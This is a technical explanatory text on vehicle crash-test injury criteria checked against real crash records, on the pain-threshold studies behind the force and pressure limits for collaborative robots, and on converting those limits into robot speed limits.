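The THOR-05F still represents a very small woman. It is 151 cm tall and weighs 49 kg, about the same as the small Hybrid III, although Auto Express' *Cars are more dangerous for women than men* calls it the first official dummy to represent the average female. The Swedish researcher Astrid Linder objects that it doesn't represent the female population, according to EcoloAuto's *THOR-05F*. Her team developed the SET 50F, a physical dummy with the build of an average woman.

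Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, reports rear-impact tests of average male and average female dummies at 16 km/h in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. Researchers chose these seats because crash records had shown a significant difference in how well they protected women and men from neck injury. The two dummies responded noticeably differently, and Svensson concludes that tests with one cannot show how the other would respond. Two seats are a small sample, but the results are evidence against using an average male dummy to represent all adults.

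NHTSA is collecting data from average-sized women's bodies, partly to decide whether it needs an average female dummy. Adding dummies is only a partial solution, because every new size needs its own limits and tests. Lotta Jakobsson, a safety specialist at Volvo, told Auto Express that even twice as many adult dummies would represent only a very small part of the population. Based on a company study she led of more than 50,000 crashes, Volvo claims that its current cars protect men and women almost equally. Volvo benefits from that conclusion, but the claim is plausible given how far the fatality gap between men and women has narrowed in new cars generally.

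Computer models of the whole body can represent a wider range of bodies than dummies can, because researchers can change a model's shape without building anything. They work like the finite-element models of the brain. NHTSA has used them to study how ankle injuries depend on sex, pedal stiffness and the distance from knee to dashboard. It has also used medical scans to add differences in rib cage shape to the models. The agency wants to develop a framework for virtual testing, but so far it has mainly used the models to study why women's injuries differ from men's.

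A model of an unusual body still has to be checked against measurements from similar bodies. NHTSA is collecting these measurements from the cadavers of women who were at least 70 or had a BMI of at least 30. Until researchers have enough of this data, simulated crashes with old or heavy women will rely partly on extrapolation from other people's bodies.

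## Checking dummy-based criteria against real crashes

If a risk curve predicts a 30 percent chance of serious head injury for drivers in a certain crash test, about three in ten drivers in similar crashes should have one. Researchers have checked such predictions against records of real crashes. Estimates from HIC have usually been fairly close to the observed rates. NHTSA's curves for BrIC, its criterion for head rotation, have often predicted many times more brain injuries than investigators find, although NHTSA's researchers dispute how critics made the comparison.

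### Matching a test to real crashes

Most of the American evidence comes from NHTSA's National Automotive Sampling System Crashworthiness Data System (NASS-CDS), which the agency later replaced with the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS). Both are annual samples of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Mueller, MacAlister and colleagues, in *Comparison of HIC and BrIC Head Injury Risk*, explain that NASS-CDS investigators visit the site, examine the vehicles and collect injury data from hospitals or coroners. Each crash gets a weight, roughly the number of similar crashes nationwide that it represents. The injury rate is the total weight of the injured drivers divided by the total weight of all drivers.

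A third database, the Crash Injury Research Engineering Network (CIREN), has detailed records of people who were hurt. It helps researchers work out what broke a rib, for example, but it can't give an injury rate because it leaves out people who had similar crashes and weren't hurt.

To check a criterion, researchers choose a crash test and look for real crashes with a similar direction, severity and overlap (the share of the car's width that hits the obstacle). They also try to match the seat belts and air bags. Then they compare the share of people injured in those crashes with the risk that the curve gives for the dummy's readings.

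The match between real crashes and tests is never exact, and the errors can go either way. Investigators usually have to estimate a car's change in speed from the damage. If they overestimate it, the comparison includes crashes gentler than the test, and the criterion looks too pessimistic. If they record an unbelted driver as belted, the injury rate for belted drivers goes up and the criterion looks too optimistic. The records also omit mild injuries that were never diagnosed, such as some concussions. Event data recorders, which log a car's movements during a crash, can help with some of these problems. Dalmotas, Prasad and Augenstein used them in *Assessing the field relevance of testing protocols and injury risk functions* to check whether air bags fire at the same time in real crashes as in tests.

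### HIC and BrIC in the IIHS tests

IIHS runs two frontal tests at 64 km/h. In the moderate overlap test, 40 percent of the car's width hits a deformable barrier, and in the small overlap test, 25 percent hits a rigid one. Mueller's team at IIHS calculated HIC and BrIC for the driver dummy in 17 moderate overlap tests and 121 small overlap tests.

To check dummy-based criteria against real crashes, researchers searched NASS-CDS for belted drivers in cars that had a good rating in the moderate overlap test. They found 880 frontal crashes, then used photographs of the damage to pick out those that resembled the test. They kept 168 crashes in which the damage was on the driver's side and at least as bad as in the test. Seventeen of these drivers had a serious head injury (AIS3+).

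| Rate or average risk of AIS3+ head injury | Moderate overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Observed in real crashes | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Predicted from HIC | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Predicted from BrIC | 27% | 32% |

On these figures, BrIC overstated the risk by a factor of about 22 in moderate overlap crashes and 7 in small overlap crashes. (The paper's text gives 18 and 6, which is lower than its averages imply.) HIC overstated the risk in one crash type and understated it in the other. It was much less accurate for severe injuries (AIS4+), predicting a 0.3 percent risk in small overlap crashes when the observed risk was 3.4 percent.

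Part of HIC's shortfall may come from the sample. Fifteen of the 17 serious head injuries happened in crashes more violent than the test, so the true rate at the test's severity is probably lower than the rate in the table. A lower rate would make HIC's underestimates smaller and BrIC's overestimates larger.

The observed rates are also uncertain because so few drivers were injured. One driver in a small overlap crash has a weight of about 119, more than a third of the weighted total of serious head injuries in that group. Without that driver, the rate would fall from 4.6 to about 3 percent. An error of this size matters a lot when judging HIC, but it is too small to explain the gap between the observed rate and a prediction of 32 percent.

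The way the drivers were hurt doesn't fit BrIC well either. Bent steering wheels, hair on pillars and facial wounds suggest that at least 10 of the 17 drivers hit something harder than an air bag, yet the highest BrIC in the tests, 1.24, came from a dummy whose head was in contact with the air bag. Mueller and colleagues also cite University of Virginia research on simulated pedestrian crashes, in which BrIC indicated a 50 percent risk of at least a moderate brain injury before the head had touched the car. IIHS later urged NHTSA not to use BrIC in frontal tests with the new THOR dummy until researchers had settled the debate.

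### The argument over the BrIC curves

Matching one test to similar crashes leaves few cases. In *Field-based Assessments of Various AIS2+ Head Risk Curves for Frontal Impact* (2015), Laituri, El-Jawahri and colleagues instead built computer models of frontal crashes, with four restraint systems to represent cars from 1985 to 2010. They used the models to estimate the injury rates that four risk curves would predict, and compared those rates with NASS records from 1993 to 2012.

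For crashes at all speeds up to 56 km/h, a concussion curve by Rowson and colleagues came closest to the observed injury rate, overpredicting it by 7 percent. For faster crashes like those into a test barrier, HIC15 came closest, underpredicting the rate by 26 percent. These are relative errors, so if 10 percent of drivers were injured, HIC15 would predict 7.4 percent. The 2013 BrIC curve was the least accurate in both comparisons, behind the 2011 version it was meant to improve on.

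A year later, Laituri and colleagues at Ford derived new BrIC curves from data on living people instead of scaled animal injuries. They pooled 4,501 cases involving Navy volunteers, amateur boxers, professional football players, racing drivers and people who had fallen. Only 63 involved a brain injury. Across all speeds, the new curves overestimated injury rates in real crashes by an average of 67 percent, compared with 9,378 percent for NHTSA's curves.

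Averaging percentages exaggerates the second figure. If a curve predicts a 1 percent risk and the true rate is 0.01 percent, the error is 9,900 percent, although the two differ by less than one percentage point. The new curves also have a weakness, since sailors and athletes may withstand more than an ordinary driver. Ford also has a stake in which curves NHTSA adopts, because it has to build cars to meet them. But the direction of the error agrees with what IIHS found.

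The Ford team then fitted curves for five other measures to the same data. Rotational acceleration matched real crashes best, HIC15 came second, and BrIC came fifth out of six, just ahead of rotational velocity. This casts doubt on BrIC, whose designers had chosen velocity because it tracked strain in their brain model. The rankings alone don't show whether the model's strain is a poor guide to injury or the crash data are too rough to separate the measures.

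NHTSA researchers Takhounts, Hasija and Craig replied in *BrIC and Field Brain Injury Risk* that their critics had compared different mixes of crashes. NHTSA's oblique tests hit the car at 20 to 30 degrees, whereas about half of real frontal crashes of similar severity are head-on. When the researchers simulated crashes of a mid-sized car at nine angles, BrIC averaged 0.55 in a head-on crash and 1.14 at 30 degrees towards the passenger's side.

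A simple average over the nine angles gives a BrIC of 0.78, which corresponds to a 24 percent risk of a serious brain injury. When Takhounts and colleagues weighted each angle by how often it occurs, the average fell to 0.605 and the risk to 3.40 percent, compared with an observed rate of 3.34 percent.

The mix of angles does have to match, but the close agreement is partly an artefact of the order of the calculation, which averaged BrIC first and then converted that average to a risk using the curve. The curve is steep, so the few crashes with a very high BrIC cause far more than their share of the injuries, and averaging first hides their effect. The correct order is to find the risk at each angle and then average the risks.

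The paper's figures show that this matters. About 10 percent of the crashes are at angles where BrIC is above 0.854, and the paper gives a risk of 34.7 percent at that value. These crashes alone would injure about 3.5 percent of all drivers, which is already more than the paper's total. Adding crashes at 10 degrees towards the driver's side raises the figure to at least 4.2 percent. So weighting removes most of the discrepancy but not all, at least for a simulated car whose structure did not deform.

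The reply is also less convincing against Mueller's results. Her team chose crashes with an overlap similar to the test's and excluded any that were milder, so mild or head-on crashes can't explain the low injury rates they observed.

IIHS has since turned to DAMAGE. Mueller (2025), in *New crash test metric can help address more types of brain injuries*, explains that BrIC can overstate the effect of successive impacts, but DAMAGE doesn't because it follows the head's rotation over time. IIHS calculated DAMAGE for about 800 dummies, and for about 60 of them it picked up potentially harmful head movements that HIC had missed. IIHS now records the scores but doesn't yet count them in its ratings. Only injury records could show whether DAMAGE or HIC is right about the cars where they disagree.

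### Chest, neck and thigh

The other curves in NHTSA's star ratings have had mixed results. Prasad, Mertz and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of the Field Relevance of Several Injury Risk Functions*, compared predictions from more than 300 frontal tests with injuries in real crashes of similar severity:

| Body region | Predicted risk compared with real crashes |
|---|---|
| Head | Slightly too low |
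| Chest | Slightly too low |
| Knee, thigh and hip | Much too low |
| Neck | About ten times too high |

They blame the neck error on the formula, which gives a risk of injury even when there is no load on the neck. A different published curve fixed it, but they found no published curve for the thigh that matched real injury rates. This is surprising because the thigh has the simplest criterion, force along the femur, which had predicted fractures very well in the laboratory. Dalmotas and colleagues also found that the neck predictions were the least accurate. Their chest predictions improved considerably when they used curves for older occupants, which suggests that NHTSA's choice of a 35-year-old chest may cause part of the chest shortfall.

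In an older study, *Hybrid III Sternal Deflection Associated with Thoracic Injury Severities*, Mertz, Horsch and colleagues estimated the shoulder belt force on 342 people in real crashes without having to guess how severe each crash was. The belts had a band that tore progressively to limit the force, so the researchers could estimate the force from the tearing. They then reproduced the same tears on a sled with a Hybrid III dummy. A chest deflection of 50 mm in the dummy corresponded to a 40 to 50 percent risk of serious chest injury in people. That range lies between the risks that NHTSA's later formula gives for a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old, so the two estimates are at least compatible.

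An injury risk curve can be right on average and still fail to distinguish a good restraint from a bad one. Brumbelow of IIHS says there is some evidence that shoulder belt tension in a crash test predicts real chest injuries better than the chest measurements of either the Hybrid III or the THOR dummy. Östh (2023), a technical expert at Volvo, reports no consensus that the THOR can predict chest injuries in vehicle tests, even though its chest behaves more like a person's than the Hybrid III's does.

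Brumbelow looked for a reason by comparing where ribs broke in 121 belted drivers aged 50 or over and in 86 cadaver tests with fairly modern restraints. Nearly 70 percent of the drivers' broken ribs were on the side nearer the middle of the car. In cadavers restrained by a belt and a knee bolster but no air bag, 70 percent were on the opposite side. The tests with an air bag and no knee bolster came closest to the real pattern, which is odd because most real drivers would be expected to hit the bolster.

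His explanation is that living drivers' hips slide forward more and their upper bodies tip forward less than cadavers' do, possibly because drivers brace against the steering wheel. Body size could also contribute, since the median driver weighed 80 kg and the median cadaver 62 kg. If he is right, researchers have been tuning dummies and chest criteria to a movement that is less common in real crashes than in the laboratory.

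### Ratings and deaths

A rating combines several criteria, and IIHS also considers how well the car's structure holds up and how the dummy moves, so a rating could be useful even if the individual risk curves are poor. *Reassessing PMHS Rib Fractures in Front Sled Tests* (Brumbelow, 2024) cites several studies in which overall frontal ratings correlated with the risk of death and with injuries to several body regions. Mueller also writes that, in comparable crashes, people in cars with good IIHS ratings are less likely to die than people in poorly rated cars. Brumbelow and Mueller both work for IIHS, which issues the ratings.

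Head-on collisions between two cars are a good way to test whether dummy-based scores predict real deaths, because both drivers are in the same crash. Kahane's 1994 study of such collisions for NHTSA found that belted drivers had a 15 to 25 percent lower risk of death in cars with good test scores. Other researchers found no relation between the early scores and death rates. Weight complicates all such comparisons, since a heavier car protects its driver in a collision with a lighter one whatever its barrier-test score.

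### Designing to the test

Car makers know in advance how testers will crash their cars. The small overlap test, which IIHS introduced in 2012, exposed weaknesses in cars that had done well in existing tests. With so little overlap, the obstacle can miss the car's front frame rail, which would otherwise take much of the load. In this test, the 2013 Honda Fit's safety cage collapsed, and the dummy's head slid off the air bag and hit the instrument panel.

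Car makers responded, but they improved the driver's side first, which was the side IIHS tested. The passenger side can hit a tree just as easily, so the hazard was no reason to start with one side.

Mueller's team compared three models before and after changes:

| Model | HIC before and after | BrIC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota RAV4 (2013, 2015) | 283, 163 | 0.60, 0.57 |
| Mazda 6 (2012, 2014) | 148, 331 | 0.62, 0.68 |
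| Honda Fit (2013, 2015) | 517, 651 | 0.92, 0.89 |

The RAV4's stronger structure stopped the head from hitting the instrument panel, and the car's rating rose from poor to good. In the new Mazda, the head stayed on the air bag but struck the steering wheel through it, so HIC more than doubled. The Honda's head reading got worse in the same way, although its overall rating rose from poor to acceptable because the cage held up much better. The new Honda may well be better for the driver overall, but a designer looking only at HIC would have rejected it.

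Some improvements clearly help in real crashes. Mueller and colleagues cite estimates that front air bags reduce the risk of head injury in frontal crashes by 29 percent, and that side air bags with head protection reduce the odds of death in side crashes by 37 percent. Real crashes vary far more than the tests do, but air bags work in many of them because head injuries commonly come from hitting something hard.

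The record for chests is worse. Brumbelow reports that the risk of serious chest injury hasn't fallen despite general progress in frontal crash protection, possibly because a belt can lower the chest reading by letting out more webbing, which lets the driver travel further forward. That does little harm in a test where the air bag is straight ahead, but it could be dangerous in a small overlap crash, where the driver may slide past the bag.

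### When a wrong risk still gives the right ranking

A criterion can exaggerate risk and still be useful for comparing designs. If a curve overstates every head injury risk by a factor of ten, the car with the lowest predicted risk still has the lowest actual risk in the group for that injury in that type of crash.

In the IIHS tests, BrIC greatly overstated the danger but correctly rated small overlap crashes as worse for the head than moderate overlap ones. HIC was much closer to the real rates but got the order wrong. This is only one comparison, and BrIC may have got the order right for the wrong reason, because most of its high values came from air bags and free head movement. It also barely changed between the old and new versions of the three redesigned cars, so their engineers would have learned little from it.

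Errors in absolute risk become more serious when a rating combines several body regions. Suppose car A has a true risk of 4 percent for the head and 1 percent for the neck, and car B has 6 percent and 0.5 percent. NHTSA's formula for joint risk gives about 5 percent for A and 6.5 percent for B, so A is safer. If the neck curve overstates risk tenfold, the joint risks become 13.6 percent for A and 10.7 percent for B, so B looks safer. Dalmotas and colleagues found that the ranking of real vehicles also depended heavily on which risk curves were used, particularly for the neck.

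A buyer comparing two similar cars on one measurement therefore needs only a criterion that ranks them correctly. An engineer who must weigh a lower chest reading against a higher head reading needs to know the actual risks, and so does a regulator deciding how much risk a limit should allow.

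## How pain experiments became robot force and pressure limits

ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, lists the highest force and pressure that a robot may apply to each part of the body. The pressure limits come from an experiment in Mainz, Germany, in which 100 volunteers pressed a button when the pressure from a small plunger began to hurt. The force limits come mostly from older literature. Later experiments suggest that many of the pressure limits are too high, but they do not establish how well pain-based limits protect people from sharp objects.

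### Types of contact

The same push can be harmless or dangerous depending on how long it lasts and whether the body part can move away. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) classify contacts by both features in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*. For duration, they follow ISO/TS 15066, which separates the first half second of a contact (the transient phase) from any longer pressing (the quasi-static phase).

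Suppose a robot arm swings into a worker's hand. If the hand is in mid-air, the arm knocks it aside, and the contact is transient and unconstrained. If the hand is against a wall, it can't recoil, so the contact is constrained. The contact becomes quasi-static, which engineers call clamping, if the arm then keeps pushing for more than half a second.

Kirschner and colleagues treat constrained contact as the worst case, because the body part can't move away from the blow and the robot may then crush it. They add that a factory can often design the workspace to remove places where a body part could be trapped. Accidental blows to a free hand are harder to rule out without slowing the robot.

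### The Mainz experiment

German accident insurers needed limits before they had good measurements. DGUV's research institute, the IFA, searched the literature and injury databases and set initial values for impact force, clamping force and pressure, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. These values went into a 2009 recommendation on workplaces with collaborative robots. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes them as guideline values from literature studies and "random laboratory tests".

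The Mainz study, DGUV's project FP 317, ran from 2011 to 2014 and was meant to supply measured values. In each test, the researchers pressed a plunger with well-rounded edges and a face 14 mm square against one of 29 points on the body, while vacuum mattresses and other supports held the volunteer still. The force rose almost steadily by 2 to 5 newtons per second, and volunteers pressed a button when the feeling of pressure turned into pain. Sensors recorded the total force, how far the plunger had sunk into the tissue, and how the pressure varied across its face.

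According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), the researchers tested each point three times on each of the 100 volunteers, whom DGUV considers a representative group. This produced about 9,000 usable measurements, but the limit for any one point depends on only about 100 people.

Only the volunteer can tell when pressure becomes pain, whereas an X-ray can confirm a broken rib. DGUV acknowledges that the pain threshold differs between people, and in the same person from one time to another. The slow, steady push helped volunteers judge precisely when pain began, but it also meant that the experiment produced no information about impacts.

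### Why each body part has two limits

A robot can hurt someone with a small hard corner or with a broad flat surface. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), the final report on a later series of German pain studies, explains why one number can't cover both. Nerve signals from the skin converge in the spinal cord, which passes them on only when their sum exceeds a threshold. A corner can exceed it by producing a few strong signals, because the pressure is high at one spot, while a broad surface can exceed it by producing many weak ones, because the total force is large.

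The standard therefore limits the pressure for small contacts and the force for large ones. In the simplified model that Behrens and Pliske use, the highest permissible force F depends on the contact area A:

F(A) = p_max × A, if A ≤ A₀

F(A) = F_max, if A > A₀

Here p_max is the pressure limit, F_max is the force limit, and A₀ is the area at which the two give the same force. Suppose the limits for a body part are 80 newtons per square centimetre and 160 newtons. The maximum permissible force is then 80 newtons for a contact of 1 square centimetre and 160 newtons for any contact of 2 square centimetres or more. Nobody knows A₀ in advance for a real contact, so engineers have to check both limits.

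The Mainz study supplied the pressure limits for slow pressing, and the force limits came from the literature. For impacts, the committee doubled the slow-pressing limits. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which reports a 2024 trial at Kyung Hee University in South Korea, says this matches earlier findings that an impact has to be about twice as forceful as a slow squeeze before it hurts. But the factor of two was an estimate for the whole body, and the committee had no measurements of it at most of the 29 points.

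### What the 75th percentile means

Behrens and Pliske define DGUV's 75th-percentile limit as the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds. Three quarters of the thresholds are at or below that value, so about three quarters of the tests have already caused pain by the time the load reaches the limit. The "75th percentile" could be misread as the share of people who feel no pain at the limit.

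When the researchers pressed slowly on the breastbone with a blunt probe, the lowest pain threshold was 9.9 newtons, the median 59 and the highest 158. They propose the third quartile, 90 newtons, as the limit. A robot pressing at this limit would hurt most people a little. It would probably hurt the most sensitive people more, because they first felt pain at a fraction of that force.

The percentile describes the Mainz pressures well enough, but probably not the original force limits, because those didn't come from a single group of volunteers. Sources also disagree about what the force limits represent. Behrens and Pliske say that the whole ISO list indicates the onset of pain, while the Kyung Hee paper relates the force limits to the onset of injury. DGUV allows for either, depending on the risk assessment, and defines the onset of injury as swelling or a minor bruise.

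### New measurements in Magdeburg

Behrens and Pliske call most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 provisional, because no complete set of verified limits existed when the committee published it. To produce one, the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg ran three studies between 2015 and 2019, partly as DGUV's projects FP 411 and FP 430. The researchers tested 112 people in five groups and collected about 29,000 results.

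For slow pressing, the researchers used the same kind of apparatus as in Mainz. For impacts, they built a pendulum that weighed about 6 or 16 kg and could swing at up to 1.25 metres per second. Straps and cushions held the body part in place. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before the impact. The researchers raised the speed in small steps until each volunteer said "stop".

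A blow ends before the subject can react, so the results are interval-censored, meaning that the pain threshold lies somewhere between the forces of the last painless blow and the first painful one. The Fraunhofer team used the midpoint of the two forces, which is a reasonable estimate when the force increases in small steps.

They tested every point with two probes: the 14 mm aluminium square from Mainz, which they call semi-sharp, and a 30 mm disc of soft foam. The only exception was the neck muscle, which they did not test because their physicians thought a load there might affect nearby nerves that control vital functions, and that a volunteer could lose consciousness and fall. The team estimated the neck muscle's force limits by multiplying those for the jaw muscle by 1.1, the ratio between the two muscles in the Mainz data.

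At all 28 points, it took significantly more force to cause pain by impact than by slow pressing, and more with the foam disc than with the aluminium square. These results support the basic structure of the ISO table, but its doubling of the slow-pressing limit for impacts is less well supported. For blunt contact, the ratio of the impact limit to the slow-pressing limit ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at the last joint of the forefinger, and it was below 2 at 17 of the 28 points. Doubling the limit is therefore cautious for fingers but too generous for much of the body. The head is a particular concern, because the ratio was only 1.3 at the forehead and 1.4 at the jaw muscle.

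### The dispute over the pressure limits

The Fraunhofer team also repeated the Mainz experiment with a control group of 11 people, and their pressure limits came out much lower at many points. These are some of the results, in newtons per square centimetre:

| Point | Slow pressing, Mainz (used in ISO/TS 15066) | Slow pressing, Fraunhofer | Impact, Fraunhofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 50 |
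| Thigh muscle | 250 | 80 | 160 |
| Palm, non-dominant hand | 260 | 70 | 290 |
| Forehead | 130 | 110 | 170 |
| Middle of the shin | 220 | 210 | 410 |

The two studies roughly agree where bone is close to the skin and disagree where there is a thick layer of soft tissue. At 18 of the 28 points, the Mainz limit for slow pressing is higher than the Fraunhofer limit for impacts. If both were right, a slow squeeze of the abdomen would need nearly three times as much pressure as a blow to cause pain, although every comparison of forces shows that a blow needs more force than a squeeze.

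The measured forces are another reason to doubt the Mainz pressures. The two studies' pain thresholds were much closer in force than in pressure. In the Fraunhofer control group, the third-quartile force for the abdomen was 34 newtons, which averages about 17 newtons per square centimetre over the face of the plunger. Pressure varies across the face, so a peak of 40 is believable, but a peak of 140 would be eight times the average, which is hard to reconcile with tissue as soft as the abdomen's.

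Behrens and Pliske conclude that the Mainz limits don't represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they strongly recommend their own figures for future standards. They add that a South Korean study from 2019 got similar results. Their case is good but incomplete. Eleven people are a small group on which to base a limit for every worker. The pressure-sensitive film in the Fraunhofer tests also didn't cover the whole face of the probe, so the team had to fill the gaps by interpolation.

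If the Fraunhofer figures are right, the error grows when engineers double the limits for impacts. Doubling the Mainz limit for the abdomen gives 280 newtons per square centimetre, more than five times the 50 that the Fraunhofer team measured.

DGUV says the standards committees have the new results and will take them into account in the next revision, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept the old limits.

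### Impacts on people who are free to move

The Fraunhofer team strapped body parts in place even for impacts, although a worker's arm would usually swing away. In the Kyung Hee trial, researchers left the body parts free and swung a pendulum of about 13 kg at the upper arm and thigh of 37 men aged 19 to 32, starting at 0.8 metres per second and going up to at most 2. They used a wedge with an edge rounded to a radius of 5 mm and a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm, choosing both shapes to resemble the outer surfaces of common industrial robots.

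The wedge generally caused pain at a lower force than the cylinder. The paper concludes that a single force limit for each body part may not be enough for robots of different shapes. The researchers also tried to measure pressure, but they discarded those data because the contact was too brief and the film didn't cover the surface evenly. This is a practical problem for the standard too, because a pressure limit is of little use if engineers can't measure pressure reliably.

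The force limits from the trial were higher than Fraunhofer's and lower than those in ISO/TS 15066. They were plausibly higher than Fraunhofer's because the men's limbs could move and the impactors touched a larger area than the foam disc. Whether the ISO limits are too high is harder to judge, because the trial covered only young men and two muscular parts of the body, and the Fraunhofer tests had found most of the points with a low ratio between impact and slow pressing elsewhere. Two members of the team worked for Safetics, a company in Seoul.

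### Whether avoiding pain prevents injury

The human trials are reassuring about blunt contact. The Fraunhofer team checked the skin for swelling and bleeding after the tests, and its insurer never had to settle a claim in nearly five years. The team also reports that the forces that caused pain in the arms and legs were much lower than those that can cause severe injuries. At Kyung Hee, a dermatologist helped assess the skin and found redness after two blows to the thigh with the wedge, but no bruises.

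These trials show that people can usually feel the first pain from a blunt object without being injured. But a limit at the 75th percentile exposes sensitive people to loads well above their own threshold, and the researchers never tested those loads on them. If a volunteer said "stop" at 20 newtons, the researchers didn't go on to 90. It is reasonable to expect no lasting harm from the higher loads, since less sensitive volunteers took them safely, but this assumes that people who feel pain early don't also bruise early.

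None of these studies compares the limits with injuries at work. Car safety researchers did not learn that some of their risk curves were wrong by a factor of ten or more until they compared them with records of real crashes. A similar comparison for robots would need records of the force, the shape of the contact and the injury. It would also need records of contacts that hurt nobody, which few workers would have a reason to report.

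### Points and edges

DGUV advises robot users to avoid pointed or sharp contours, but some tasks require them, such as driving screws with a screwdriver. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, point out that the ISO thresholds assume a contact area of at least 1 square centimetre, and that researchers know much less about injuries from sharp objects than from blunt ones.

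Force and pressure limits both work poorly for a tool with a small tip, such as a screwdriver. Fraunhofer's limits for an impact on the back of the non-dominant hand are 250 newtons of force and 470 newtons per square centimetre of pressure. If the tip touches 1 square millimetre of skin, the pressure limit allows only 4.7 newtons, which would rule out almost any useful movement near a hand. The force limit alone would allow 250 newtons, which could well drive the tip through the skin. An engineer also can't tell from either limit how fast the robot can safely move the screwdriver.

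Kirschner's team couldn't test this on volunteers, so they dropped weights on pig dew claws, the small toes at the back of the foot, which resemble human fingers in structure. They also used chicken drumsticks, mainly for comparison with thinner skin. The weights ranged from about 0.5 to 8 kg and landed at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Each carried an aluminium impactor shaped as a 90-degree wedge, a pointed corner, or a sheet 1.5 mm thick. The specimens rested on a support and couldn't recoil, so the contact was constrained. The team did 351 impacts on pig claws and 117 on drumsticks, then cut the specimens open to look for deeper damage.

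These are the average forces at which they found cuts in the skin and injuries to the bone, in newtons:

| Impactor | Skin cuts, pig | Skin cuts, chicken | Bone injuries, pig | Bone injuries, chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 1,279 | 93 | None seen | 137 |
| Pointed corner | 496 | 78 | 796 | 95 |
| Sheet | 860 | 94 | 1,469 | 168 |

The forces varied widely around these averages. For cuts in pig skin from the pointed corner, the standard deviation was 391 newtons, so some of the cuts probably happened below 250 newtons. All three impactors cut chicken skin at around 100 newtons or less. A force limit that suits a blunt robot arm can therefore be too high for a sharp tool. A robot can comply with the force limit in the ISO table and still cut someone, although the table isn't meant for contact with sharp tools.

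### Pigs, chickens and people

The main objection to this research is that the choice of animal changes the result for skin cuts by a factor of 6 to 14. Skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 mm thick, while chicken skin is 0.6 to 1.5 mm and pig skin is 1 to 6 mm. Slaughterhouses also treat pig skin with heat, which makes it tougher. The threshold for human skin probably lies between those for chicken and pig skin, but that range is too wide for setting a limit.

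The evidence is better for bone. Chicken bones, which are hollow, broke easily. The sheet injured the bone in the pig claws at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 newtons. In an earlier experiment, researchers trapped the fingers of human cadavers in car windows, and most fractures began between 1,011 and 2,129 newtons. The ranges overlap well, but a car window is shaped differently from the sheet, and at least one human finger broke at only 291 newtons.

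Dead tissue also can't bruise. Kirschner's team often saw imprints in the skin and couldn't tell whether a living person would have bruised there. Blunt contacts near the pain limits are more likely to cause bruises than cuts, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether the limits are right for blunt robots.

### Speed and mass instead of force

Kirschner and colleagues recorded which combinations of speed and mass caused each injury, because a robot can control its speed directly and calculate its effective mass (the share of its mass that takes part in a collision). They then tested this approach with a robot arm that trapped pig claws against a wooden wall. A screwdriver moving at 0.1 metres per second, with an effective mass of 1.5 kg, hit the bone region in 16 of 19 attempts. A circuit board moving at 0.2 metres per second, with an effective mass of 1.92 kg, hit it in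 all 13 attempts. The collisions left imprints but caused no cuts or deeper injuries.

The result is encouraging, but with no injuries in 16 hits, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 17 percent. The speeds are also very low. The team suggests that trapped hands could avoid open injuries at up to 0.5 metres per second, or 1 metre per second if the robot is light enough. But their second paper says of the same drop tests that speeds of 0.25 metres per second and above "easily caused skin cuts".

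That second paper covers unconstrained contact. Kirschner and colleagues mounted pig feet on one pendulum, which represented a human arm, and struck them with another, which represented a robot with an effective mass of about 3 to 9 kg. They ran 720 impacts with the same three shapes. For the heavier of two simulated arms, this is how often the skin was cut:

| Impactor | All speeds up to 2 m/s | Below 1 m/s | Below 0.5 m/s |
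|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 32% | 8% | 0% |
| Pointed corner | 63% | 32% | 17% |
| Sheet | 40% | 6% | 0% |

When the foot could recoil, injuring it took masses and speeds more than twice as high as in the drop tests, and no bone broke completely. The back of the foot, which stands in for the back of a hand, withstood the wedge and the sheet better than the dew claws did.

The paper describes the probability of injury below 0.5 metres per second as low. That is fair for the wedge and the sheet, but a one in six chance of a cut from the pointed corner is not low for a robot that might touch someone several times a day. The lighter arm caused no cuts below that speed. Kirschner's team thinks the difference between the two arms is probably not meaningful, because pig skin varies so much and they tested only a few specimens under each condition.

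All of these impacts were roughly perpendicular to the skin. A blade or the edge of a metal sheet can also slice the skin by sliding along it, and both papers leave such shearing contact to future research. An engineer who used their data for a tool that moves sideways across a hand would be relying on tests of a different injury mechanism.

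## Converting a force limit into a speed limit for a robot

A robot's controller can set the arm's speed but not the force of a collision, so engineers have to convert each force limit into a speed limit in advance. ISO/TS 15066 does this with a model of two masses and a spring. Some of the model's simplifications make robots slower than they need to be, and others could let a robot hit someone harder than the limit allows.

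### Two masses and a spring

In the model, a robot of effective mass m_R moving at speed v hits a stationary body part of effective mass m_H. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the soft tissue.

As the spring compresses, it slows the robot and pushes the body part away. The force peaks when the spring is shortest, and at that moment both masses are moving at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H). The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision, and the spring holds the difference:

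½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of U = F² / (2k). If F is the force limit, U is the most energy the tissue may store, and the highest permissible speed is:

v_max = √(2U / μ) = F / √(μk)

(Zanella and colleagues derive the same result, but the last version of the formula in their paper has a misprint that leaves U outside the square root and drops the 2.)

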